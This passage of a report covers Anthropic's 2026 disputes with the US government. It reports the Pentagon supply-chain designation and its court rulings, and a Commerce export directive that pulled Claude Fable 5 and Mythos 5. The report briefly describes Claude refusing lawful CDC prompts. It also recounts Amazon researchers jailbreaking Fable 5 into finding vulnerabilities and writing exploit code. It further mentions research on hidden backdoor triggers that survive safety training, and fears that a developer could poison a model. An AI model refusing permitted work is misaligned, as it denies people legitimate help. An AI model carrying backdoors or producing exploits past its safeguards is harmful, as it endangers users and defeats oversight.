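Anthropic did not change its promise about training. It said in September that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". It had already told customers in June that it would not use the stored conversations to train new Claude models, and Pogorelec reports that under the new system it will not use them to train its safety classifiers either. But nobody had pressed Anthropic to break this promise. Customers wanted it kept, and monitoring for misuse did not require training on their documents, so its survival is only weak evidence that Anthropic would keep it under pressure. The June rule did make the promise harder to rely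 on, because Anthropic then held conversations it could have trained on, and customers would have had trouble finding out if it did. Anthropic has far less opportunity to break the promise when customers store the conversations under their own keys.

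## The Pentagon's demand for any lawful use of Claude

Business customers got Anthropic to soften its retention rule because they could switch to another supplier. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was also a customer, and it wanted Anthropic to drop two restrictions on military use of Claude. When Anthropic refused in February 2026, the Department labelled the company a supply chain risk, which also limits what defence contractors can use. Two federal courts have since ruled on the label, one for Anthropic and one for the government.

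### The terms before the dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. OpenAI, Google and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) sets out Anthropic's side of this history.

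By January 2026, Anthropic had already loosened its terms for the military to allow offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It kept two bans throughout, one on "mass surveillance of Americans" and one on "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons fire without human involvement.

These bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts and had no technical means of blocking a forbidden use. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but the monitor could not intervene and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The public therefore had to trust the Department to obey the terms, and Anthropic might never have learned of a breach.

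The Department did not treat the restrictions as a danger at the time. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and before March 2026 it had recorded no supply chain risk from the company.

### Why "lawful" was not enough for Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for AI tools. The Department asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered the Department to include "any lawful use" language in all its contracts for AI services.

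Under such a term, the law is the only limit, and it permits a good deal in both areas that worried Anthropic. US agencies can buy location records and other commercial data about Americans without a warrant, and an AI model could combine them into profiles of millions of people. The Department's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves.

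In emails to the Department, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Suppliers ordinarily give such warnings about their products, and this one might no longer apply as models improve. He also argued that in surveillance, AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address", and this objection would become stronger with better models.

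Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions during the talks, and in December 2025 it offered to consider exceptions to the last two. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, officials would have had to call Anthropic in real time to ask for one. Anthropic meant the offer to be flexible, but it gave the Department its best argument, because no commander wants to ask a company for permission during an operation.

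### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account the government has not disputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from federal agencies and military contractors, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, although the first treated it as too dangerous for the military to use.

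On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the US military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a military aircraft supplier from using Claude for payroll.

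The formal justification came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices a day later. That week the Department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

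Michael's memo cited Anthropic's contract terms, its public statements, its ability to change how Claude behaves, and an incident connected with the January operation in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude, and Michael wrote that this raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the designation, Amodei had told the Department that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

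### Two laws and two courts

The Department designated Anthropic under two statutes, which differ in scope and in how a company can challenge them:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any federal agency |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
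| What that person might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Notice to the company | The statute requires none | Notice and 30 days to respond, which an agency can postpone in an urgent case |
| Court | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |

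Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March. Jones Walker explains that only the § 3252 letter was before Lin, in San Francisco, while the § 4713 designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit in Washington. Soon after Hegseth's announcement, Lawfare noted that no court had interpreted either law and that nobody knew of an American company the government had designated under them. The laws' definitions ultimately mattered more than their procedures, which Lawfare had called the key difference between them.

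The courts' first rulings differed. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction against the § 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a conflict, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That designation still blocked contractors from using Claude on defence contracts, MeriTalk reported.

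### Whether a usage restriction is a supply chain risk

Lin held in August that Anthropic did not meet the definition in § 3252. She reasoned that Congress wrote that law to deal with covert acts such as planting malicious code, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term.

She also found no basis for the main fear in Michael's memo, that Anthropic could disable or change Claude during a military operation. A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot access it on the Department's systems. To alter Claude's behaviour, the company must train a new version, which the Department tests and can decline to install. By the summer the government's lawyers had dropped that claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was otherwise no riskier than any other developer's.

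On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit decided the other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), for the government by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in § 4713 to cover anyone who may alter a product's design or operation to deny the user some function. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

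The majority did not need to find that Anthropic had a kill switch, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Department cannot rely for long on AI systems "trapped in amber". This only partly answers Lin's point about deployed models, since the Department would still test a new version before using it.

Military tests could miss behaviour that a developer has hidden in a model. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained models to behave well until a particular trigger appeared, and standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. But any developer could plant such a trigger, and the government gave Lin no evidence that its tests were inadequate for Claude.

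The majority's reading fits the words "any person", but it covers far more than Anthropic. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so any of them could deny the military some function. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried at the May hearing that Anthropic's model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions apply equally to rival models.

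Anthropic stood out because it had told the Department which uses it opposed. A buyer can reasonably take that as a sign of what a supplier may do later. But a rival that had the same objections but kept quiet would have looked safer, so the ruling gives developers a reason to be less open.

### Less intrusive measures and notice

Both statutes allow an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, but Lin found that Hegseth had repeated the statutory wording without considering any alternatives. His letters to congressional committees also left out the discussion of alternatives that § 3252 requires.

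The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's choice of "a clean break", saying that the Department would otherwise have faced the delay and cost of a "granular inquiry" into how each of its main contractors used Claude. This reason better supports acting against subcontractors than labelling a company whose products the Department buys itself. The Department can easily stop its own purchases, but Claude may also be inside a contractor's software or have been used to write it.

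Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could deal with subcontractors, and she noted that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo. One rule she cited generally prohibits subcontracts above $45,000 with companies the government has barred. But it exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a contractor might argue that the standard version of Claude is one.

The courts also disagreed about notice. Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process, because the company could have corrected the mistake about remote access if officials had asked first. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the need for speed justified hearing from Anthropic after the decision. It treated any breach of the statute's notice rule as harmless, because the Department sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, considered the company's reply and refused on 3 June to change its decision.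 That reasoning favours officials who decide first, because their later refusal to reconsider becomes evidence that earlier notice would have made no difference.

### Retaliation for speech or for refusing a term

Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and nobody in the record mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk rose when Anthropic began engaging "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in his post.

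The D.C. Circuit agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but it found that the Department had excluded the company for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for that advocacy.

The judges were partly reviewing different decisions. Lin reviewed the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which included insults and sweeping bans, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the § 4713 designation. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. But both courts considered Michael's memo and drew opposite conclusions about his motives.

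Hegseth had made the term compulsory in January, so Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Department stopped buying Claude. But he also forbade contractors to have any commercial dealings with the company, an order that the government's lawyers conceded had no statutory basis. The refusal does not explain that order, and Lin's finding of retaliation fits it better.

One of the government's arguments before Lin also undercuts the majority's explanation. Its lawyers said the Department feared that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have avoided punishment by accepting the term. If she was right, Anthropic's refusal cannot be the whole reason for the designation.

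### Judge Henderson's dissent and the rehearing petition

Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the third member of the D.C. Circuit panel, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness. In her dissent, she argued that "manipulate" must refer to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts because § 4713 lists it with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that it does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

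Clearinghouse summarises her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition, but the passages Bot Mutiny quotes from the dissent contradict this. The summary is probably missing the word "not".

A weakness in her reading is that Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, which suggests that the others may not require malice. But the majority's reading leaves almost no limit on whom an agency can exclude. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

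On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the majority gave the Secretary and other officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's.

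The full court rehears a case only if a majority of its active judges vote for it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was undecided when he wrote on 20 November. A rehearing would normally cancel the panel's ruling, but it would not by itself lift the label, which took effect in March and the judges have refused to suspend.

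### Who should set the limits

The government's strongest argument is about democratic control. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they cannot remove Amodei. If every important supplier set its own limits on lawful operations, officers would have to plan around many companies' policies. The D.C. Circuit majority described the "deeply sobering prospect" of an over-restricted model shutting down and causing an operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

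A minor episode in 2025 gives this fear some support. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic's safeguards had obstructed lawful public work, though nobody at the agency alleged bad faith, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". But he objects to a supplier that sells the military a critical product and "reserves control over lawful military uses" of it (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

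Anthropic's best reply is that a seller may set terms that the buyer is free to decline. The Department knew about the two bans when it bought Claude. Amodei acknowledged that the Department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". A ban agreed in advance leaves commanders free to use a different tool and gives Anthropic no say in whether an operation goes ahead. A developer also knows more than its customers about where its model fails.

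The two sides are closer on this principle than their public statements suggest, because both accept that the Department can buy from someone else. Lin said so explicitly, and her orders do not require it to use Claude. Anthropic's position was weakest on exceptions, because its December proposal would have given it a role in decisions during operations. The government's argument justifies rejecting that proposal and choosing another supplier, but it is a much less convincing reason to label an American company a security risk for stating its terms openly.

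### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Department with AI. OpenAI published some of the agreement's wording, which lets the Department use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

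The weapons clause adds little to existing prohibitions, and the Department writes some of the rules it depends on. OpenAI said the agreement holds the Department to the rules in force when the two signed it, which would help if the Department later relaxed them. Outsiders cannot check that claim without the full contract. The surveillance clause goes further, but the word "intentional" leaves room for dispute about data on Americans that the military collects while looking for something else.

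OpenAI's practical safeguards could matter more than its contract terms. The company said it would supply the models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep security-cleared employees involved. These measures may let it block some misuse even though its terms are looser than Anthropic's, which Anthropic had no way to enforce. Amodei, whose company had just lost the customer to OpenAI, called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff.

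The D.C. Circuit's reasoning also extends to those filters, because a company that controls the filters on a military model can deny the user a function, which is what the majority meant by "manipulate". OpenAI is safe from the label mainly because it accepted the Department's term and the Department trusts it.

Other developers conceded at least as much. Press reports in February 2026 said that xAI had agreed to let its AI be used for all lawful purposes on classified systems. In April the technology news site The Information reported that Google had agreed to let its AI be used for "any lawful government purpose". The contract reportedly says Google's AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful government decisions. On those terms, the restriction is closer to a statement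 of intent than a ban.

If the developer found out that the Department had broken one of these limits, it could complain or perhaps end the contract. But before withdrawing over a disputed use, it would have to consider what happened to Anthropic.

### What refusing cost

The Department's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told Lin that the government's measures together could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions" of dollars, at least 20 times that amount. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration.

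Anthropic made the estimate of billions itself, and it includes the effects of bans that Lin has since blocked. The government pointed to the company's growing revenue as a sign that it had suffered little harm. Lin gave this argument little weight because the growth came after her injunction had restored much of Anthropic's position.

The remaining designation affects purchases unrelated to the two disputed uses. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that government contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might stop just to avoid having to prove that Claude played no part in its military work.

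Anthropic's break with the government was incomplete. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, began deploying the company's Mythos model in April, according to news reports that Lin cited. Clearinghouse reports that the Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, but the government's lawyers argued before Lin that the company had not yet lost its federal contracts.

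Anthropic kept its restriction and lost the Pentagon as a customer, but it could afford the lost revenue and two simultaneous lawsuits. A smaller developer with one or two government customers might have to give in before a judge heard its case. Refusing is also riskier now, because the government could answer a lawsuit over a § 4713 designation by citing a ruling that its motives do not matter.

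## The export directive that withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's contract term because a supplier may turn down a customer, but it could not defy an export directive without risking prosecution. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered it to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model. Anthropic switched both off for all customers that evening. Fable 5 did not return until 1 July, after the company had made the government several promises about these and later models.

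### What Anthropic had said about release and withdrawal

Anthropic had always treated release as its own decision. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in 2023, describes how the company tests models for dangerous abilities and chooses safeguards to match, and leaves the final decision to the company's leaders. In April 2026 they limited an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Less than three months later, Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough for a public version. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out this quick change of position on launch day.

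Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) restated the company's launch position, which did not claim that those safeguards were perfect. According to the company, government, private and internal testers had spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. None had found a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities, but Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. It planned to keep jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch attackers through monitoring, and had imposed its unpopular 30-day retention rule for that reason. Under that plan, Anthropic would respond to a narrow jailbreak by repairing the safeguards while keeping the model on sale.

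On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic also promises customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It had promised at least six months in a version of the page from August 2025, so it had already shortened the period voluntarily. The current page has no exception for government orders.

Strictly, the June shutdown did not break this promise, which covers planned retirements that free computing capacity for newer models, because Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and later restored it. But according to the page, requests to a retired model fail, and for almost 19 days so did requests from customers who had built products on Fable 5.

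### Nine hours on 12 June

The two sides describe the start of that day differently. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official said the government spent hours early on trying to get Anthropic to pull the new model. A company source told Axios that on a 1 p.m. Eastern call, the government cited a "national security threat" and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic promises its customers 60 days' notice. In *The week that changed AI*, Herrera and Nolan (2026) cite a source familiar with Anthropic who said officials had not raised such a threat before. The company did not comply. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access at about 10 p.m.

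Some later accounts conflate the phone call with the letter. The law firm Spencer Fane writes in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply with the letter. In Axios's chronology, that deadline applied to the earlier phone call, for which nobody has reported a legal basis. Before the letter came, Anthropic was free to argue and did. According to Herrera and Nolan, the letter took effect immediately and warned of criminal and civil penalties.

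### How an "is informed" letter works

The United States requires licences for some exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Most controlled items appear on a published list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can bypass the list by sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it needs a licence for a named item. In 2022 BIS used such letters to restrict Nvidia's sales of advanced AI chips to China, weeks before it issued a general rule.

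Lutnick relied on 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It lets BIS require a licence if there is "an unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Lutnick wrote that officials feared this would happen with Fable and Mythos, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A company may apply for a licence, but BIS refuses by default, so in practice the requirement is close to a ban.

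The letter also covered foreigners living in the United States. Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, because they could take the knowledge there. Under Lutnick's letter, a Canadian programmer's use of Fable 5 in San Francisco would therefore have counted as an export to Canada. The general export rules do not count permanent residents or refugees as foreign persons, but they do count people on work and student visas.

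Axios' *Scoop*, the first report of the letter, said the letter applied to every location outside the United States and every foreign person within it. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know each user's location and nationality. A user's IP address indicates their rough location but not their nationality. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and no time to build one, so it cut off everyone. With a few weeks' warning, it might have kept some service going by asking business customers to certify who their users were.

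The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included some of the people best able to fix the safeguards. Lutnick exempted them in a second letter two weeks later, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Allied governments lost access too. The UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when they were withdrawn, and the European Union had been offered Mythos days earlier.

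### Whether the law reaches that far

Mayer Brown's lawyers doubt that Commerce had the authority it claimed. In January 2025 the department issued a rule controlling the export of some models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned, but the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Fable 5's customers never receive its weights; they send prompts to a server and get answers back. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill now before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

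Another difficulty is that § 744.22 applies to about ten countries, while Lutnick's letter covered the whole world. The government could answer that a narrower rule would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agent can use a front company in Canada or a stolen American account. But a ban on foreigners does little about stolen American accounts, a risk that would justify better checks on all customers. Mayer Brown accepts that the public evidence of the models' abilities gives BIS some factual basis for its fear, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

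Lutnick also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies essential to national security. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter as a whole was "on very shaky legal ground". He also saw a possible First Amendment problem, because courts have treated published computer code as speech.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June over the directive. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada, and it said that losing Fable 5 was doing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to the business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual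 right to use the model and argued that the directive exceeded the 2018 Act. Legion dropped the case once access returned, and no judge ruled on the directive. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) quotes one of Legion's lawyers as saying that the case had always been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

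Legion's case would have been hard to win. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the law that courts ordinarily use to review agency actions, so a challenger must generally show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon in two courts, chose to negotiate this time. A lawsuit might have taken months, and the company was losing sales of its best models every day.

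### What Congress asked

On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, which the Office of Rep. Liccardo published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what technical evidence supported the directive, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade Commerce to lift the controls. One question concerned the 2018 Act, which the members read as requiring agencies to consult each other and notify the public before the government controls an emerging technology.

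Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said at a hearing in July that no interagency review of the directive had taken place and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments also review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. More departments therefore review a company's request for an exception to the ban than reviewed the ban itself. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies when it should be writing rules that apply to everyone.

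### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that the immediate cause was a report by researchers at Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors and also sells access to its models. The researchers had prompted Fable 5 in a way that got past some of its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also described the finding to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, though he said he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

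Officials say they then spent hours trying to get Anthropic to act and turned to export controls as a last resort. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

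A source close to Anthropic disputed this in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that officials had given the company no details and that it had never refused to fix anything. The source said Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times beforehand and heard no objection. The company called the jailbreak minor. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

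These versions conflict less than they seem to. The repair took about two weeks, so a demand to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model within 90 minutes was in effect a demand to withdraw it. Amodei could have refused to withdraw the model while being willing to fix the jailbreak.

The technical evidence favours Anthropic. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people normally ask when defending a system. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. The government has not published a technical reply.

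But officials were worried about more than this one jailbreak. One told Axios that other models were not a threat because they fell short of Mythos, and that the new models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. By this reasoning, it did not matter that Haiku could produce the same code, because a small gap in a much more capable model's safeguards is more alarming when the next gap might expose its greater abilities.

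Officials had also grown suspicious of Anthropic before the launch. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that, after officials had approved a list of Mythos users, the company added about 50 organisations, including a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecoms company promptly when the government asked. The National Security Agency (NSA) was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report may have settled an argument already under way inside the government, and the phrase "last resort" applies only to the final day.

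Kessler told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments were the job of another part of Commerce, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested its old and new safeguards and consider them "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI already thought so on 12 June, its assessment of the safeguards does little to explain the ban. But CAISI may have reached that view later, or the evaluation behind the ban may have concerned the underlying model rather than the safeguards.

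### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks reached an impasse two days later. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that the mood improved after co-founder Tom Brown took a leading part and Amodei stepped back.

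On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners", all American organisations. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* explains that the exemption also covered their foreign employees. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned first while Fable 5 stayed off the market, although the alarm had been about a hole in Fable 5's safeguards. This sequence makes sense if officials trusted a list of approved users more than any technical barrier. A list of organisations also avoided the need to check each person's nationality.

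Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors exchanges with the main model and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only a technique the company had studied for two weeks, so it does not show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. The change also made the product worse for ordinary programmers, because the classifier blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8.

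Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) welcomed the renewed access for allies but argued that such abrupt policy changes were bad for security. It argued that cutting off foreign governments and safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that countries would need in a crisis caused by AI.

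### What Anthropic promised in return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June listed three undertakings by Anthropic, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The company's announcement of the same day describes its commitments in more detail, and they correspond roughly as follows:

| In Lutnick's letter | In Anthropic's announcement |
|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks proactively | The new classifier, round-the-clock monitoring of the main channels for reporting jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research |
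| Cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models | Early government access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release |
| Report malicious activity to the government | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and threat reports before the company publishes them |

Anthropic also promised to work towards a common, voluntary security standard for the industry. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability, though its simplicity might raise its score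 for how easily someone can turn it into a real attack. With an agreed scale, the two sides might have argued on 12 June about the technique's severity rather than about whether the company was being serious.

Some of these commitments were not new. Anthropic had voluntarily let government testers examine its models before release for nearly two years. Ending that cooperation in May would have drawn some criticism, but Anthropic could now quickly lose its best products for doing so. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could bring the controls back "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

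This gives the promises far more force than an ordinary public pledge has under consumer-protection law, but only the government can enforce them, and officials can waive or reinterpret them in private. The phrase "should circumstances change" also lets Commerce act even if Anthropic has kept them all. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers had represented Legion, notes that the letter sets no criteria for reimposing the controls and offers customers nothing.

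Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity could conflict with its older promise not to volunteer users' data to governments except in an emergency. The company can keep both promises if it reports methods and patterns without naming anyone. It has not said in its published commitments whether a report may identify a customer, and officials investigating an attack would probably want to know who the customer was.

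### A voluntary framework with export controls behind it

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The NSA director would use classified tests of cyber ability to decide which systems were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which they could choose together with officials.

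One section of the order states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls what happened to Anthropic a stark contradiction of that provision. The contradiction is weaker in law, because the provision only prevents officials from citing that section as a source of licensing power, and a later clause preserves whatever authority departments already have under other laws. Lutnick used the export statutes, so he did not need the order. Still, developers who had read the order as an assurance that they could release models without permission had good reason to feel misled.

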